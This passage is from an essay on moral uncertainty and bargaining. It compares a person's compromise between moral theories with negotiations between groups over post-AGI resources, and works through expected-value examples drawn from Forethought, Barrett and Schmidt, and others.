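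Under this rule, old promises to a theory's agent don't bind a person who has abandoned that theory. In the example with goods D, E and F, suppose she buys 100 units of D on the first occasion and becomes certain of theory 1 before the second. She then spends the second 100 units on E, and theory 2's agent gets nothing for its earlier concession. That seems acceptable, since she now thinks theory 2 is false. But if the agents could foresee such a change, they would have less reason to make concessions. Lloyd avoids this problem by stipulating that the agents believe any contract about future choices will be enforced.

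The delegates could instead bargain once over complete plans, with a branch for every way the person's credences might change. They could then insure against their theories losing credence. But the plan would be even more complicated than one that covered only her choices, and it might require her to keep promises made to the delegates of a theory she no longer believed. At the extreme, the delegates could agree on a single goal for the rest of her life. She could then be bound to pursue that goal even after learning that it was mistaken, unless it left room for new moral ideas.

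Lloyd's agents at least have a reason to welcome moral inquiry. In one of his cases, a compromise is worth 900 on each of two theories, and each theory's preferred option is worth 1,000 by its own standard. An infallible oracle offers to reveal which theory is true. Each agent is certain that the oracle will endorse its own theory, so both would give up as much as 100 units of value to ask. MEC recommends giving up the same amount. One of the agents will be disappointed, but the person will know which theory to follow.

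### When to settle a cosmic bargain

Groups can actually make a deal like Tom and Eve's instead of asking what they would have agreed to, but they have to make it while they are still uncertain of the outcome. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some of the most valuable agreements about the long-term future may be possible only before or early in an intelligence explosion, a period when AI would greatly speed up technological and intellectual progress. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) It compares these agreements to home insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house.

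In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser only 1. Both countries value resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase is worth the same. Each would therefore accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, and an equal split would give each 5,000.

The gains shrink as the outcome becomes clearer. The table shows how much would be left to divide after each side received just enough to accept a deal.

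| Chance that the United States wins | Share of resources left over |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 8.8% |

Both sides would accept an equal split only if each has at least about an 8 per cent chance of winning. Once one side has clearly won, they can no longer make a deal. Forethought adds that agreements made before the parties know how they will fare may also be fairer, because later agreements depend more on each party's power and ability to make threats.

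This argument doesn't apply to groups that value resources linearly. An even chance of 10,000 units or 1 gives such a group 5,000.5 units on average, slightly more than the 5,000 guaranteed by an equal split, so it has no reason of its own to prefer the guarantee. A group that is unsure which values are correct may still want the guarantee, because an equal split would keep more than one set of values in existence and keep moral trade possible.

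Linear groups can gain from another kind of early deal, in which they insure others against a shortage of resources. Forethought imagines two people, Annie and Bob, who will either both have 100 units or both have 10, with equal probability. Annie values resources linearly and Bob values them logarithmically. They agree that he will give her 30 units if resources are plentiful and she will give him 8 if they are scarce. The deal raises Annie's expected holdings from 55 units to 66. It also makes Bob's gamble worth as much to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6. But if resources turn out to be scarce, Annie has only 2 of the 20 units and is swamped, much as Tom was.

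Groups could make deals that depend on moral discoveries. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a totalist view is correct, one on which value adds up across lives. For Ava, resources would do 100 times as much good if totalism is correct as they would if it is not. Ben values them equally either way, and each has 50 units. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if totalism proves correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it does not. Ava's expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4. Forethought shows that the gains from such trades are limited. Even with many trading partners, Ava could multiply her expected impact by at most about ten, because the chance that totalism is correct is one in ten. The parties would also need a judge they both trusted to settle the moral question, and Forethought suggests that advanced AI might serve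 as one.

Forethought points out that people may be easier to satisfy before they are rich, which gives groups another reason to care about when they bargain. In the earlier example, a party with mixed wants secured its first hundredth of the resource before bargaining. Waiting halved its linear rival's share but gained the party only about 5 percentage points of its own attainable value. The linear party would strongly prefer to bargain early, but it could not persuade the other to do so. Both value any further resources linearly, so compensating the other party for not waiting would use up everything the linear party gained from bargaining early. Unlike groups that are insuring each other, which both lose by waiting, these groups will disagree about when to negotiate because delay only moves resources from one to the other.

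Distance is another reason not to wait. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* discusses how the speed of light limits negotiation, and the option of compromising before groups spread out. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a group there would wait roughly five million years for a reply to an offer sent to the Milky Way. Checking that a distant group was keeping its promises would take just as long.

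The main argument against an early bargain is that the parties may not yet be wise enough to make it. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. People who cannot imagine wanting a galaxy might make the same mistake, or might sell because of a moral view they would later abandon. Enforcement is also uncertain, since courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce the transfer of income from a contract that does not yet exist. If governments auctioned the galaxies, people could stake money they already had, but if governments gave the galaxies away, most of the wealth would arrive after the deal.

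A temporary agreement would reduce the risk of a permanent mistake. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a group that had become more powerful by the time an agreement came up for review could demand better terms, and both sides might race to strengthen their positions beforehand.

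It seems better to settle early who gets which share and to decide later how to use it. Groups lose the chance to insure each other as they learn who is winning, but they can make better decisions about what is valuable as they learn more about morality. Forethought raises the possibility of restricting early deals to ownership. It also suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10 per cent of their eventual claim. This limit would matter most for linear groups, which might otherwise give up everything in the universe they turn out to live in.

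## Credence and power: where the analogy fails

The same formulas can describe one person's moral doubts and a negotiation over galaxies, but this doesn't establish that bargaining works well in both cases. The argument from one to the other is that bargaining is a good way to handle conflict between moral theories inside one person, and that groups with different values conflict in the same way as theories do, so bargaining between groups will also lead to good outcomes.

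Philosophers have mostly used the analogy in the other direction, from people to theories. Plato described the state as the soul writ large, and Newberry and Ord call their parliament the "state writ small". They think the likeness is "more than skin-deep" because real parliaments also have to reconcile deeply held values. Kaczmarek and colleagues start from everyday life. People bargain from early childhood, with parents, friends and even enemies, so it seems natural to treat a disagreement between theories in the same way. But if bargaining between theories is appealing because it resembles bargaining between people, it can't also be independent evidence that bargaining between people works.

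It is also uncertain how well bargaining handles conflict between theories. The Nash rule finds sensible middle options, but applying it to one decision at a time can produce a result that is worse according to every theory. Newberry and Ord also point out that MEC is based on expected utility theory, which most philosophers accept as the way to handle empirical uncertainty, while politics has no accepted solution on which to base a moral parliament. Specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

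Mathematically, groups conflict in the same way as moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues compare the problem of moral uncertainty to social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. Moral theories take the place of people, and each theory's ranking of options takes the place of a person's preferences. Both problems are about finding the best compromise, so a theorem about one often applies to the other, which is why cyclic majorities can arise in both. MacAskill and colleagues use the analogy to support MEC, which corresponds to maximising a weighted sum of people's utility, while Kaczmarek and colleagues quote MacAskill's version of it in support of bargaining. The analogy doesn't favour bargaining or settle what the weights should be.

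Kaczmarek and colleagues examine a different argument from analogy, that MEC must be right for moral uncertainty because expected utility theory is right for empirical uncertainty. They object that gamblers can measure every outcome in money, while two moral theories may have no common unit. Absolutist deontology only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and scalar utilitarianism only ranks outcomes as better or worse. They conclude that MEC needs some other support, not that it is wrong. Similarly, because theories differ from groups, the success of bargaining inside one person gives little reason to expect bargaining between groups to turn out well, though it still may.

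### Evidence and history

A person's credence in a theory should depend on the evidence and arguments for it, whereas a group's power depends on its history, including wars it has won and wealth it has inherited. Forethought suggests that even the spread of liberal values may be partly an accident. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic, and if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian.

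Power also changes what people believe. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US federal government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

The view that a group of beings matters is at a particular disadvantage when those beings cannot add to its support. It can have excellent arguments behind it and very little power. Forethought points out that many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and organising. Chickens and people who do not yet exist can't do that, and someone might even design digital minds never to complain.

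One reply is that a view's popularity is itself evidence. In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2024) argue that a law is typically less likely to be justified when more reasonable people object to it, especially if they made up their minds independently. Suppose you are undecided on a yes-or-no moral question, and each person you ask has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If ten people independently give the same answer, the odds in its favour are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and your credence should be about 98 per cent. If nine of them copied the tenth, your credence should be only 60 per cent. Making the ten people more powerful would not change either figure, because power is not evidence that a view is right.

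Credences are shaped by history, as power is, since someone who grew up among utilitarians will probably find utilitarianism more plausible. But she can lower her credence once she notices this, whereas a group that realises it became powerful by luck remains just as powerful.

The best reply is that if shares ought to follow credence, someone has to decide whose credence counts. Barrett and Schmidt describe three ways to apply moral uncertainty to a government. We could appeal to each person's own credences, ask what follows from any rational set of credences, or treat society as having credences of its own, based on its members' beliefs. The third approach raises the questions of whose beliefs to include and how to combine them. Rival groups would probably disagree about all of this, and each could claim that its own view deserved the most credence. They can usually agree more easily on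 who is powerful. Bargaining based on power may therefore be the only way to avoid a fight, which is a good practical reason to accept it, but not a reason to think that the correct view will do well.

The two kinds of bargaining also combine different things. Forethought distinguishes procedures that give people what they want from those that pool their best guesses about what is right. A morally uncertain person is trying to pool guesses, while groups that divide up galaxies may only be satisfying wants. Someone who wants a galaxy for a particular purpose may not care whether that purpose is the best one.

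### Who can complain

Nobody can wrong a moral theory, although writers on moral uncertainty often use the language of fairness. MacAskill and colleagues want each theory to have an "equal say", and Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory's representative a "fair share" of the person's property. Suppose Jane, who had equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, reads a convincing argument and abandons anti-natalism. Its imaginary representative loses control of half her savings, but nobody has grounds for complaint. If a government read the same argument and confiscated half the property of every anti-natalist, the anti-natalists would have a serious complaint, even if the argument was sound.

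One can reply that treating theories fairly is just careful reasoning. If Jane chose a scale on which one theory always decided the outcome, she would in effect have settled the question she was supposed to be unsure about, and treating the theories equally guards against this. That seems right, but it makes fairness a rule about evidence and doesn't show that a theory is entitled to any money. If James gives 30 per cent of his fund to animals, he can't justify this by saying that he owes it to the theory on which they matter. He may owe something to the animals, if that theory is true. Otherwise he has to argue that splitting the fund is a reasonable response to doubt, which defenders of MEC deny.

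Fairness can justify a compromise even with a group whose view is almost certainly false, because its members still have claims as people. In this respect, the case for compromise is stronger between groups than between theories. But fairness doesn't support weighting groups by their power, as they would in practice. A group that is weak because its members' grandparents lost a war would get less, though its members' claims are no weaker.

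### Laws that people can live with

Barrett and Schmidt connect these questions about people to moral uncertainty. They start from public reason liberalism, a family of political theories on which a state may impose a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person. They ask whether moral uncertainty supports this principle, and they assume MEC throughout.

They find several reasons for it. If some reasonable people think a law is wrong, there is a significant chance they are right. Imposing the law on them may also be disrespectful or damage social trust. This is bad under some theories and unimportant under others, but justifying a law to people is not bad in itself under any plausible theory, so someone who is unsure should give it some weight. Many theories also require a special justification for coercion, and no plausible theory requires one for leaving people alone.

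The case is stronger when a law fails the principle only if a reasonable person finds it intolerable or no better than having no law. Barrett and Schmidt illustrate this with two reasonable people who have to choose a law.

| Option | First person's view | Second person's view |
|---|---|---|
| Pass nothing | Terrible | Terrible |
| Law 1, a compromise | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Law 2, the first person's favourite | Excellent | Terrible |
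| Law 3, the second person's favourite | Terrible | Excellent |

Law 1 is the only option acceptable to both. It would probably also win under MEC if each view had a credence of about 0.5. At equal credences, it wins if "acceptable" is better than the midpoint between "excellent" and "terrible". If "excellent" is worth 10, "acceptable" 2 and "terrible" −30, Law 1 scores 2 and the other two laws score −10 each. If "terrible" were worth only −4, Laws 2 and 3 would each score 3 and Law 1 would lose.

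Bargaining would favour Law 1 too, but Barrett and Schmidt's principle gives no extra weight to powerful people. A reasonable objector who owns nothing counts as much as one who owns a thousand galaxies. This makes the principle a useful test of a cosmic compromise, since a deal could reflect the balance of power exactly and still be intolerable to a weak minority.

The principle is harder to defend when people disagree about who matters morally. Suppose a tax on meat would greatly reduce animal suffering, but some reasonable people think animals have no moral status and find the tax intolerable. Farms kill more than 100 billion animals a year, so even someone with a credence of 0.05 that factory farming is wrong should regard it as disastrous in expectation. Barrett and Schmidt conclude that public justification is a weighty consideration, but that a government may override it when the stakes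 are high enough. It counts for more when more people object and when their objections are stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on MEC. The reasoning that lets a credence of 0.05 override other people's objections resembles the reasoning that led Heiyau to devote her life to insects. In a Nash bargain weighted by credence, a theory with a credence of 0.05 would usually have much less influence. Barrett and Schmidt leave to later work the question of how other approaches to moral uncertainty would change their result, and suggest that bargaining might be especially fruitful to investigate.

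Still, the exceptions Barrett and Schmidt identify are central to a bargain over the universe. They mention animals and people in the far future, and the latter would make up nearly everyone affected by the division of the galaxies. All the bargaining groups could accept a deal that was terrible for beings none of them cared about. Barrett and Schmidt's principle would not rule out such a deal, because a law can pass their test and still be wrong if no reasonable person holds the correct view.

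### Bluffs, promises and absent parties

The delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so we can assume they are honest. Most voting systems give voters some incentive to misrepresent their preferences, as Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s. Newberry and Ord say they could avoid this problem by stipulating that the delegates don't do this, just as they stipulate that the delegates believe in a lottery that never takes place. Kaczmarek and colleagues likewise assume that the theories' representatives bargain in good faith.

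Real groups would have good reasons to lie. Suppose two groups have equal weight and get nothing without a deal. One values resources linearly, and the other needs only 1 per cent of them. If both are honest, the Nash solution gives the second group its 1 per cent. If the second group pretends to value resources linearly, it gets half, and it can later trade the surplus 49 per cent for favours or influence. A bluff can also prevent a good deal. In the Milky Way case, if the majority convinced the utilitarians that it wanted every galaxy as much as they did, there would seem to be nothing to trade, and each side would keep what it had.

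People can also deceive themselves about how much credence they give a moral theory. A man who wants a new car may become more confident in common-sense morality when he goes to buy one, because it permits the purchase. But he has only himself to deceive, and he gains nothing by exaggerating a theory's claims unless he already wants what it recommends.

Broken promises may be easier to prevent. If superintelligent AI can make the unbreakable contracts that Forethought imagines, real groups' promises would be about as binding as those of imagined delegates, who are assumed to keep their word. However, these contracts would only guarantee that groups do what they agreed to do. Finding out whether they lied about what they wanted would also require a way to inspect their motives.

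A contract also does not help anyone who is not there to sign it. In a moral parliament, even a theory with 1 per cent of the credence automatically gets a seat, but a few powerful people or a hostile majority could shut a group out of a contract.

People who care about an absent party can bargain on its behalf. If most people are indifferent to digital minds, a minority who cares about them could pay the majority to treat them well. Forethought thinks this could considerably improve digital minds' welfare if the cost was low, but how much it would help depends on the minority's wealth and on what the majority charges. A person's moral parliament can also omit a theory she has never heard of, but any theory she finds plausible gets a seat without anyone paying for it.

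### Judging a deal without knowing who is right

A morally uncertain person may have to decide whether to support a deal that groups around her are negotiating. Forethought says that what ultimately matters is how good the world is after trade, according to the correct view. Since she doesn't know which view is correct, she should care how much most views benefit. One way to make this precise is to judge each outcome by its expected value, using her own credences.

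Suppose there are three views, S, A and B. S is satiable and needs only 1 per cent of all resources, while A and B are linear and have incompatible aims. Her credences are 0.5 in S, 0.3 in A and 0.2 in B. The groups that hold these views have 90, 1 and 9 per cent of the power, and each group's initial share of the resources equals its share of the power. Each view assigns a value of 0 to having no resources and 1 to the most it could attain.

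Without trade, S achieves its full value, and A and B achieve 0.01 and 0.09. The expected value is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.521

Nearly all of this comes from S. If either linear view is correct, the future has less than a tenth of the value it could have had. But S's supporters have 89 per cent of the resources to spare, and the table shows what happens if they pass these on in different ways. In the last column, everything on B counts for twice as much.

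| Outcome | Final shares of S, A and B | Expected value | Expected value if B counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.90, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.521 | 0.539 |
| Surplus divided by power | 0.01, 0.099, 0.891 | 0.708 | 0.886 |
| Surplus divided by credence | 0.01, 0.544, 0.446 | 0.752 | 0.842 |
| All the surplus to A | 0.01, 0.90, 0.09 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| A also takes B's original share | 0.01, 0.99, 0 | 0.797 | 0.797 |

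On the original scale, whether the surplus changes hands matters more than who gets it. Even if it all went to B, the expected value would rise from 0.521 to 0.699, and the choice of recipient can add at most another 0.089.

We would expect the division by power if A's and B's supporters bought the surplus in proportion to their wealth. It is also the Nash solution when the groups are weighted by power and nobody gets anything without a deal. B's supporters get nine times as much as A's, although the judge finds A more plausible. If she ran a Nash bargain between A and B in her own head, weighted by her credences, A would end up with 59.4 per cent of the resources and B with 39.6 per cent, for an expected value of 0.757. That is slightly higher than the figure in the table because the final holdings, rather than only the surplus, match her credences.

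If she followed MEC, she would give the entire surplus to A. Splitting it in proportion to her credences lowers expected value by 0.036, but the future then achieves at least 44.6 per cent of what is possible whichever view is correct. If A gets all the surplus and B is correct, it achieves only 9 per cent.

In the last row of the table, giving B's original share to A raises the expected value by 0.009, so a judge who looked only at this number would approve. The calculation leaves out whether the transfer has a victim. There would be none if A and B were theories in one person's head, but between groups the transfer would mean confiscating everything that B's supporters own for a tiny expected gain.

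The scale matters as much as the credences. If each view's best outcome is set at 1, using the whole universe as A recommends counts for no more than giving S the 1 per cent it needs. If every score on B is doubled, the ranking of the last four outcomes reverses, and the division by power beats the division by credence. A and B tie when B counts 1.5 times as much as A, since 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The parties can bargain without settling this comparison, but the judge needs it to decide which bargain is better.

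The scale can also determine whether S keeps anything. If both ideals count equally, moving S's last 1 per cent to A loses 0.5 in expected value and gains 0.003. If A's ideal counted more than about 167 times as much as S's, the gain would exceed the loss, and under MEC she would want A to have everything, although she finds S more plausible. If the first 1 per cent of resources is equally valuable on every view, A's ideal counts 100 times as much as S's, so S keeps its share.

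On any scale, passing on the surplus is better than no trade, because S loses nothing and at least one other view gains. The judge can therefore support some trade without comparing the views. Forethought also recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy. On the original scale, the expected value would be 0.3 if A's supporters controlled everything, and giving S 1 per cent would raise it to 0.797.

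### Many people with the same doubts

So far the judge has been one uncertain person, and each group has held a single view. But if most people are uncertain, their separate decisions may add up to a compromise that nobody negotiated. For example, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that if many donors each flip a weighted coin like James's, their combined donations come close to a split.

If 10,000 donors give the same amount, and each flips a coin with a 70 per cent chance of favouring poverty, poverty has about a 95 per cent chance of getting between 69.1 and 70.9 per cent of the total. The averaging works much less well when wealth is concentrated. If one donor holds half the money and thousands of others share the rest, poverty gets about 85 or 35 per cent, depending mostly on that donor's coin.

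Power also matters when donors' credences differ. Suppose one donor has 90 per cent of the money and a credence of 0.2 in the theory that favours poverty relief, while nine others share the remaining 10 per cent equally and each have a credence of 0.9. The ten donors' average credence is 0.83. But if they all split their own money in proportion to their credences, poverty relief gets only 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 27 per cent of the total.

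Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer to work out how an uncertain person should decide before asking which rules have good effects when many people follow them. A donor who cares about the overall split should look at what others are giving. If poverty is already getting more than its share, she should give all her money to animals instead of flipping a coin. And if a single decision settles how every galaxy is used, there are no other coin flips to balance it.
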